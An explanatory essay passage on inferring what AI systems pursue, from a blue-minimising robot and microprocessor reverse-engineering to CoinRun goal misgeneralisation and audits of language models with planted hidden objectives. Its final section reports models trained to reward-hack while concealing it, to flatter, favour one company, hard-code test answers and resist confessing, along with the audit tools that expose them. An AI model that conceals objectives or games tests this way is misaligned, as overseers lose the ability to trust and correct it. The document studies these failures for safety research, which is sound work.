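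Next, somebody puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not resist, although the lens will stop it destroying blue objects. It does not compensate for the lens either, and starts firing at yellow things.

Giving the robot human-level intelligence in a separate module would not help, because even if the module understood holograms perfectly, nothing would connect its knowledge to the laser. An observer could try to make the proposed goal fit the robot's behaviour by complicating it, for instance to "minimise whatever the present camera registers as blue, except holograms". Alexander calls this overfitting, which means adjusting a theory to each new observation until it explains nothing else.

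He concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and does not maximise or minimise anything. If there was a goal, it belonged to the people who built the robot. They may have wanted to fight terrorists who wore blue uniforms and had no holograms or lenses, and they wrote a rule that would work under those conditions.

### A planner that behaves the same way

The hologram and the lens do not prove that the robot has no goal. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai described a robot that plans ahead and yet behaves in the same way. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when it fires at it:

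```
utility(grid) = -(number of blue cells)
predict(grid, fire at a blue cell) = grid with that cell no longer blue
predict(grid, do nothing) = grid
choose the action with the highest utility(predict(grid, action))
```

If the camera shows one blue cell, the predicted utility is 0 for firing and −1 for doing nothing, so the robot fires. When the robot fires at the hologram, this prediction is wrong every time, but the program has no way to revise it. With the lens in place, yellow objects appear as blue cells in the grid, so the robot fires at them. This robot has a goal and fails to achieve it because its model of the world is too crude.

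An observer who could only watch therefore couldn't tell the rule from the planner. Alexander can rule out a goal only because he has told us what the program is. Someone with access to both programs could also test the difference by editing the planner's prediction so that firing never changes a cell's colour. Firing and doing nothing would then both have a utility of −1, so the planner would no longer rank firing above doing nothing. This test is the software equivalent of devaluing a rat's pellets, but it can't be run on the original robot, which has no prediction to edit.

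Dai asked what the planner "actually wants", given that the world is not really a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants to minimise the number of blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent goal in the real world. Another suggested that the planner might find a mirror and destroy its own camera so that it would never see blue again. The code shows that Dai's version would have no reason to attack a camera, because its model does not include one.

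A third commenter thought the question mattered only for humans, who can say what they would want if their picture of the world turned out to be wrong. Someone replied that a robot could also give a thoughtful answer and then go back to firing at blue. The dispute is about how to extend a goal to a world that the agent's model doesn't describe. The planner's code specifies its objective exactly, but only in terms of the grid.

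### Three games on one chip

The programs so far are only a few lines long. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a much larger system that engineers also understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

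Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an unknown animal, and tested whether standard methods from neuroscience could reveal how the microprocessor worked. They had far better data than any brain researcher, since they could record every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

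| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors that affected a single game form simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. The finding that the chip seems to have "Donkey Kong transistors" is therefore "grossly misleading", according to Jonas and Kording. If *Donkey Kong* were the only one of the three games that subtracted two numbers before drawing its first picture, damage to a subtraction circuit would stop only *Donkey Kong* among them, but it would also stop any fourth game that subtracted early. A game may also have failed because a transistor was stuck on and disturbed its neighbours, not because the game needed that transistor.

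The chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and reads the next one. Its wiring is the same whichever game is running, and the rules that distinguish *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall* are in the game programs. A person could therefore understand the transistors perfectly and still not know the object of *Donkey Kong*.

Other methods also produced a mix of correct and incorrect results. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest point drawn on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to particular sights. They knew that none of the five was directly related to brightness. The activity and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved between stages.

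A method for detecting which parts influence each other correctly detected that the chip's registers affect its accumulator (both are small stores of data). It failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running the game *Pitfall*. A statistical summary of all the transistors detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they reveal little about how it processes information.

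The study is strong evidence that complete data on a system's workings are not enough to explain it. It is weaker evidence about neuroscience, because a brain differs from a chip in many ways and because the games were only starting up, which uses a narrow range of the chip's abilities. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip executed, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for them.

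### One mechanism, several labellings

Someone who looks for adders already has a label in mind. The mechanism alone may not determine which label is right, as the smallest parts of a chip show. Take a part with two input wires and one output wire:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| Low voltage | High voltage | Low voltage |
| High voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
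| High voltage | High voltage | High voltage |

If high voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the part computes "and". If low voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same part computes "or". Measuring the part alone can't show which description is right, but a connection to the outside world can, for example if high voltage on the output wire sounds an alarm. Most wires connect only to other wires, though, and an engineer can reverse the meaning of an inner wire by relabelling the parts at each end.

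Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found similar freedom in artificial neural networks. They trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute it, such as:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

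To find out which method a network uses, researchers look for neurons whose activity matches the intermediate steps of a candidate method, such as "A or B". They then alter that activity and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that method. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods on their network, and both passed perfectly, each in several places. They also found many smaller parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and several valid labellings for each part. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility, so these results do not come from an incomplete search.

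Having several descriptions is not always a problem. An engineer can describe the 6502 as transistors, adders or registers, and all three descriptions are true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail and so can't be unique. Researchers can also choose a different kind of description. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some researchers in the 1990s described networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, whereas most now look for circuits.

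Méloux and colleagues, however, looked for and found explanations that conflict at the same level of detail. Their networks were tiny, so it remains unclear how many conflicting explanations a large network would allow, since each explanation would have to fit many more cases but could also draw on many more parts. They suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network.

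Objectives can be relabelled in the same way. With the names removed from its code, the chess program still gives every position a number and picks the move leading to the largest. A reader could label that number "value", or label it "harm" and take the program for one of Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy planners. The first label fits the rules of chess better, since capturing pieces usually helps a player to win. But this supports the label only if we assume that the programmers wanted the program to win, which is a normative assumption, though a very safe one.

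### Inferring a reward function from a network's activity

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, narrow the choice by assuming the network is optimal. They treat each neuron in a network of interacting neurons as an agent that either fires or stays silent at each moment. They assume every neuron acts to increase a reward that depends on the state of the whole network and on its input. They also penalize each neuron for making its activity depend closely on that of the others. These assumptions let them apply inverse reinforcement learning to neurons, as others have applied it to mice.

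To test the method, they simulated eight neurons with an input that could be −1 or 1. The reward was 1 if exactly two neurons fired when the input was −1, or exactly six when it was 1, and 0 otherwise. After optimising the network for this reward, they tried to recover the reward from the network's activity alone. The inferred rewards fell into two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the states with the right number of active neurons. This rule would have been hard to guess from the responses of individual neurons. They could also use the inferred reward to predict how the other neurons should adapt if one died.

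For networks without an external input, Chalk and colleagues derive a formula for the reward. Apart from an arbitrary scale, it is

reward of a state = sum over all neurons of log[P(this neuron's activity, given the others) / P(this neuron's activity)] + constant

Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and do the same thing 90% of the time. When they agree, the sum is 2 × log(0.9/0.5) = 1.18. When they disagree, it is 2 × log(0.1/0.5) = −3.22. Under this method, the pair counts as trying to agree.

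But a connection that served no purpose could also make two neurons agree 90% of the time, and the formula would give the same reward. It converts any regular relationship between neurons into a goal, just as a reward function can restate the turns a mouse makes out of habit. Calling the result a goal depends on assuming that the network is optimal, which the activity alone can't confirm. Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be misleading if a real network is only approximately optimal.

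One proposed check is to infer the reward under one set of conditions and see whether it predicts the network's activity under another. If the connection were useless, there would be no reason to expect the neurons to adapt so that they kept agreeing. But a real network that has a function might adapt only partly, so a failed prediction would not prove that the inferred reward was wrong.

Larger networks need further assumptions, because the number of possible states doubles with every additional neuron. Eight neurons have 256 combinations of firing and silence, and twelve have 4,096. For a ring of twelve neurons, rewarded when exactly four neighbouring neurons were active, Chalk and colleagues tried three assumptions about the form of the reward:

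- Only a few states have any reward.
- The reward depends on individual neurons and pairs of neurons.
- The reward depends only on how many neurons are active.

All three fit the true reward reasonably well in the states the network visited. But only the first two predicted how the network's activity would change when the researchers penalised dependence between neurons more heavily. This is a useful demonstration of the proposed check, although the researchers had built the network to be optimal, and a brain or a microprocessor may not be.

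### What no procedure can decide about every program

The microprocessor study led Gurushankar and Grover (2021) to propose, in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, that understanding such a system means being able to find the smallest set of changes that would give it a desired new behaviour. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every system in a broad class, even with each system's complete source code.

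The proof relies on *Rice's theorem*, a result in the theory of computation about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The robot's laser can illustrate why. Suppose somebody had a procedure that could decide, for any program, whether it would ever fire a laser. Take any program P and write a new one:

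```
run P with its own outputs disconnected
fire the laser
```

The new program fires the laser only if P eventually finishes. We could therefore use the procedure to determine, for every possible P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property.

The theorem means that no detector of behavioural objectives can take any code and always decide, for example, whether the program will sacrifice its queen. It does not apply directly to represented goals, because having them is a property of the code and not of the behaviour. Alexander's robot and Dai's planner behave in the same way, but only one of them contains a prediction and a utility function. Represented goals can still be hard to find. A program might contain a planner that it never uses, and no procedure can decide in every case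 whether a given part of a program will run.

We can still prove things about particular programs, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all of them. We can prove that Alexander's robot never fires unless the blue level is above the threshold, because the only instruction to fire comes after that test. We can also prove that the chess program always finishes choosing its move, because the search reduces the depth by one at each step and every position has a limited number of legal moves. An automatic checker can prove such things for many programs if it may answer "don't know" for others. Programmers can help by writing code that is easy to check.

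Gurushankar and Grover also solve some examples. In one small network, two bits, a and b, have to reach each of two destinations. One destination receives a directly and the other receives b directly. A shared link in the middle carries the exclusive or of a and b to both, so each can work out the bit it is missing. Changing either direct link affects only the destination that receives that bit directly, while changing the middle link affects both. Anyone who understands this can find the smallest change for each purpose without trying every possibility.

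The theorem also depends on programs having unlimited memory. Gurushankar and Grover show that if each part of a system can hold only a finite number of values, the system is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. In principle, a procedure could check every state. But 3,510 transistors that can each be on or off have up to 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations, a number with 1,057 digits, so in practice a proof has to use the system's structure.

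A proof about code also covers only the code. We can prove that the robot fires only when its camera registers enough blue, but not that the blue belongs to a terrorist's uniform. The proofs about the robot and the chess program are short because people wrote both programs in steps that others can follow. A program that learned its behaviour through training rarely has such steps.

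## A game-playing agent trained to collect coins

Training does leave one readable line, the rule that scores the program's attempts. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Its scoring rule amounts to this:

```
if the player touches the coin: reward = 10, and the level ends
otherwise: reward = 0
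```

A CoinRun agent is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and chooses which way to move or jump. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward from the scoring rule to adjust the network's connections, making an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected. Unlike a chess program, which runs its evaluation function every time it chooses a move, the trained agent doesn't use the scoring rule when it plays, so deleting the rule after training would not change its behaviour.

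In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from a simple lack of ability, which an agent would show by falling into the first pit.

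### Counting the missed coins

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

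Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward, which suggests that they had been touching the visible coins by accident too. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so some agents may be weakly attracted to the coin.

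A little variety in training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed far fewer coins when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agents go for coins anywhere.

Both experiments used small networks, and the researchers designed the levels to bring out the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples give little evidence of how often the failure happens in practice.

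### Two goals with the same reward

A second scoring rule could give 10 for reaching the end of the level and ignore the coin. In every training level, both rules would give the same reward for the same play, so the training program would make the same adjustments under either. The reward therefore can't favour an agent that pursues the coin over one that pursues the end of the level. Which of these the agent learns to pursue depends on which is easier for that kind of network to learn. Moving right is probably easier, because it doesn't require recognising a small object.

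The ambiguity can persist even if a few levels distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always finds the cheese averages 1. If training can stop at any policy that scores within 0.01 of the best, it may produce either mouse. They prove more generally that if the share of training levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the accepted shortfall from the best score, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find that policy, and the agents that learned from 2% of levels show that it need not.

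Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The mouse that heads for the corner loses only 0.01 on average, but it loses a full point in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program would keep choosing mazes like that one. In their experiments, methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The approach also requires that designers can generate the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them.

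*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for systems trained to answer honestly. If the reward comes from an evaluator's feedback, the system may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of telling the truth, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

Every successful run in the CoinRun training ends at both the coin and the end of the level, so someone watching could not distinguish between the two goals any better than the training program could. Applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of those runs would not help. The four bumblebee studies had the same weakness, because the bees' behaviour fitted both currencies. Moving the coin would resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun, whereas the ambiguity from potential shaping would remain.

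In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by inferring Alice's preferences from two of her past choices. It assumes she scores each flight by adding up weights for each unit of cost, each stop and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant infers 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and flying at night.

| Flight | Cost | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
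|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: non-stop, night (chosen) | 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night | 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day | 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: non-stop, night (chosen) | 8 | −11 | 10 |
| One stop, night | 5 | −13 | 2 |
| One stop, day | 7 | −12 | 2 |

Alice always took the only non-stop flight, so both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight she chose each time. But if a later list offers a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 9, Alice would score them −4 and −12, while the assistant would score them 4 and 11 and wrongly book the night flight.

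Armstrong and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity to address the problem in CoinRun. Their program compared the training levels with new ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person chose one, and after training on it, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. The method belongs to a company and the paper does not disclose the algorithm, so outsiders can't easily check it. But the result suggests that a single human choice supplied most of the information missing from the original training.

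### Does the agent want the end of the level?

If an agent ignores coins and runs to the end, its goal might be to reach the end, to touch the wall there or just to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested some of these possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall".

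The network also contains a *critic*, which predicts future reward and is used to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's predictions were not a reliable guide to the agent's goal. Across 950 images, they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But in the levels with a permeable wall, they were highest just before the wall, which implied that the agent would stop there, and it kept walking.

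"Move right" is still only a behavioural objective that fits the tests so far. The network may represent no destination and just respond to most pictures by going right, much as Alexander's robot responds to blue by firing. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the coin on the left, would help distinguish these possibilities. An agent that represented the far end as its goal should turn round, while one with a fixed tendency to go right should press against the right-hand wall. Even then, an agent that failed to turn round might only be confused by the unfamiliar picture.

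Shah and colleagues avoid the question by counting behavioural objectives as goals. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether a path is better explained by the system heading for some goal or by its following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading reliably to the wrong square came from a goal-seeking agent, and a 0.07 probability for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But they generated these paths by formula and did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agents. The calculation would also give a goal the higher probability whenever the rules under consideration were too simple to reproduce the behaviour.

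### Inside a maze-solving network

Looking inside the network might show whether it represents a goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these agents in detail. During that agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

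The researchers first tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner forked. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "it wants the corner" nor "it wants the cheese" describes it well. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would get the cheese. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. An agent comparing the lengths of two routes should be affected only by the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. The finding suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the approach.

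A layer halfway through the agent's network outputs 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To check that the agent used them, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

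Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. The network encodes where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves. But the edits may change where the network registers the cheese without changing its tendency to approach cheese. In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. When they subtracted that change, the agent often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the change measured how much the agent wanted cheese. These edits therefore look more like changes to the agent's beliefs than to its reward function.

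More recent studies have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that such an agent plans internally, although nobody built a planner into it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in one network, where particular channels represent the movements of the boxes. On a level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares, the plan fades and the network can't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares.

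The Sokoban agents do more than react to the current picture, which rules out the simplest explanation of their behaviour that doesn't involve a represented goal. The CoinRun agent is a different network, so it might still only react. But the Sokoban agents' plan for pushing a box onto a marked square could be aimed at the mark, its colour or its usual surroundings. To find out which, researchers would have to separate these features in new levels, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level.

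### Beetles and beer bottles

Evolution has produced similar failures. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female, and small bumps near the base reflected light much as her wing cases do. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, did not attract the males.

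For most of the species' history, a large, brown, shiny, bumpy object was almost certainly a female. Males that approached such objects left more offspring, just as agents that moved right found more coins. The bottles had the same features but were not females, and the males pursued them as capably as before. As with the human taste for sugar, fitness had shaped the males' behaviour but was not what they were pursuing. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a proxy can help, because learners with limited experience often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute for it.

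The comparison is weaker as a guide to how training works. Natural selection changes which genes are common over many generations, and the time a male wastes on a bottle does not adjust his nervous system to increase his fitness. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the connections of a single network. Genes also influence behaviour indirectly, by building a brain that may then learn. CoinRun's designers intended the agent to collect coins and can change the training levels when it doesn't, whereas nobody intended the beetles to pursue anything. The beetles show that selecting for a score can produce a system that pursues something else, but they are not evidence of how often training will do so.

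Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people are wrong to expect a trained agent to pursue its reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so it shapes the learner without automatically becoming its goal. CoinRun fits this account well, since the agent doesn't observe its reward.

An agent described by Shah and colleagues is a harder test because it could observe its past rewards. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly. Training had reinforced following, and the agent kept doing it even though it could observe the penalties.

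Turner's argument allows that an agent could come to pursue reward, since training might strengthen that pursuit too. The reward function also still matters. The same reward function produced agents that sought the coin once the coin's position varied in training, so the reward function and the training levels together explain far more than the reward function alone.

### Goals left over from earlier training

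If reward shapes a learner step by step, what an agent pursues should depend on its whole training history. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a different object. The researchers then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair they reached first.

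The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never required the agents to choose between most of these objects. For the agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a single score and assumed that the agents chose by softmax, with the scores in place of Q values. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the other pairs. This is better evidence of something like a preference than one test with a moved coin, because the same scores have to account for many choices. It is still evidence about behaviour, and the scores need not exist inside the network.

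Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in an agent that learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. One network's preference between shape and colour may therefore not hold for another.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. An object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises both until the target's score reaches 4, and shape gains four times as much as colour. An agent trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses:

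| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.80 | 0 | 3.20 |
| After further training on black crosses | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.84 |

Black gains little in the second round because the cross already supplies most of the score. If this agent now has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, softmax gives it a 65% chance of choosing the red one, even though its latest target was black.

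The real agents showed both effects. Values from the first round persisted after the second, and a feature shared by both targets made it harder for agents to learn new features. But a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted choices nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one kind of network and trained each agent only once.

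Language models also go through several stages of training, and an earlier stage can determine the effect of a later one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice.

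The pattern also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two characters and don't claim that ordinary training produces such clear-cut failures. But the reward didn't penalise answering questions labelled B, so someone who read only the scoring rule would have no reason to expect the refusals.

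## Language models with planted and unknown objectives

The rule that scored Barzdukas's small language model was short enough to read in a moment. A commercial language model has far more to examine: program code, weights (the network's parameters), training data, reward signals, and documents in which developers describe how they want the model to behave. None of this states what the model actually pursues, so people have to investigate it much as they would an animal.

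### What there is to read in a language model

A language model's code puts a piece of text through a long series of multiplications and additions and produces a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The same code can run models with very different tendencies, much as the same chip can run *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall*. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights. The versions differ only in their weights, but one flatters every user and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

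The weights carry no labels. Anyone who downloads them has white-box access, but can't look up which numbers, if any, amount to a goal.

Reward signals may be easier to read. In CoinRun, the reward was two lines of code, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it usually comes from a second neural network, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of these learned reward functions as a key limitation of RLHF. A developer can read the line of code that calls the reward model, but has to test the reward model to find out which answers it scores highly.

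A reward signal with a clear purpose can still favour unintended behaviour. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), several GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature metaphors higher than equivalent answers without them. The habit then spread into other training data. Nobody could have predicted it from the signal's stated purpose, and OpenAI had to work backwards from the behaviour to find the cause.

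Developers also publish statements of how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public framework for model behaviour. Training may bring a model closer to such a document, but the document is not the part of the program that chooses the next word. The model does process instructions given at the start of a conversation, but these can omit important facts about its behaviour. Each model in AuditBench received an instruction that it was "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", with no mention of its unusual behaviour.

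### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can test their methods by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model an objective of *reward hacking*, getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

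The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists several methods for such an audit, including searching the training data for the origins of suspicious behaviour, trying to draw out the objective through conversation, and examining the model's weights or internal activity. Marks and colleagues also introduced a conversational technique in which investigators make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may reveal its objective this way because its training against confessing applies to what it writes as the assistant.

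Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a reliable success rate. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. In a similar game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama. Some are mannerisms, such as becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, and others are closer to objectives, such as trying to make the user emotionally attached.

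The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways. They trained some models on *transcripts*, 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on *documents*, 40,000 texts about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. Some learned by imitating evasive answers, and others by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

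The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model has the target continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
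| A helper model has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. Without the helper model, the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques and did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without a helper, the investigator never used the tool.

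Tools that examine or alter the model's internal activity gave mixed results. One, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks this activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Another, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to describe the activity in words. On models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive answers, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

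No single tool was best for every planted behaviour. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and to treat everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find it. But when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models that had imitated evasive answers. Another planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

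Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. A third model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and failed to form the right hypothesis.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after extra training. An AI investigator given this comparison was much better at identifying the purpose of the training than one that could only observe behaviour. Having the earlier version of a model makes the search easier because the investigator can ignore whatever the two versions share. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles have not given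 AI investigators clear gains.

### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

A method that finds planted objectives may fail on objectives that arise by accident. The traces in those 33 models were visible even in activity on unrelated text and overwhelmed those of ordinary chat training. *Narrow Finetuning* concludes that such models are unrealistically easy to interpret, since ordinary training uses varied data and should leave weaker, more scattered signals. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into their training. The AuditBench results fit this warning, because models trained on documents about a single behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. The average success rate was only 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage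 points.

AuditBench may also understate what an investigator can find. Llama probably had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, and a correct guess about one of those would have counted as a failure. They have no official list of those quirks to check guesses against, and no such list exists for any objective that nobody planted.

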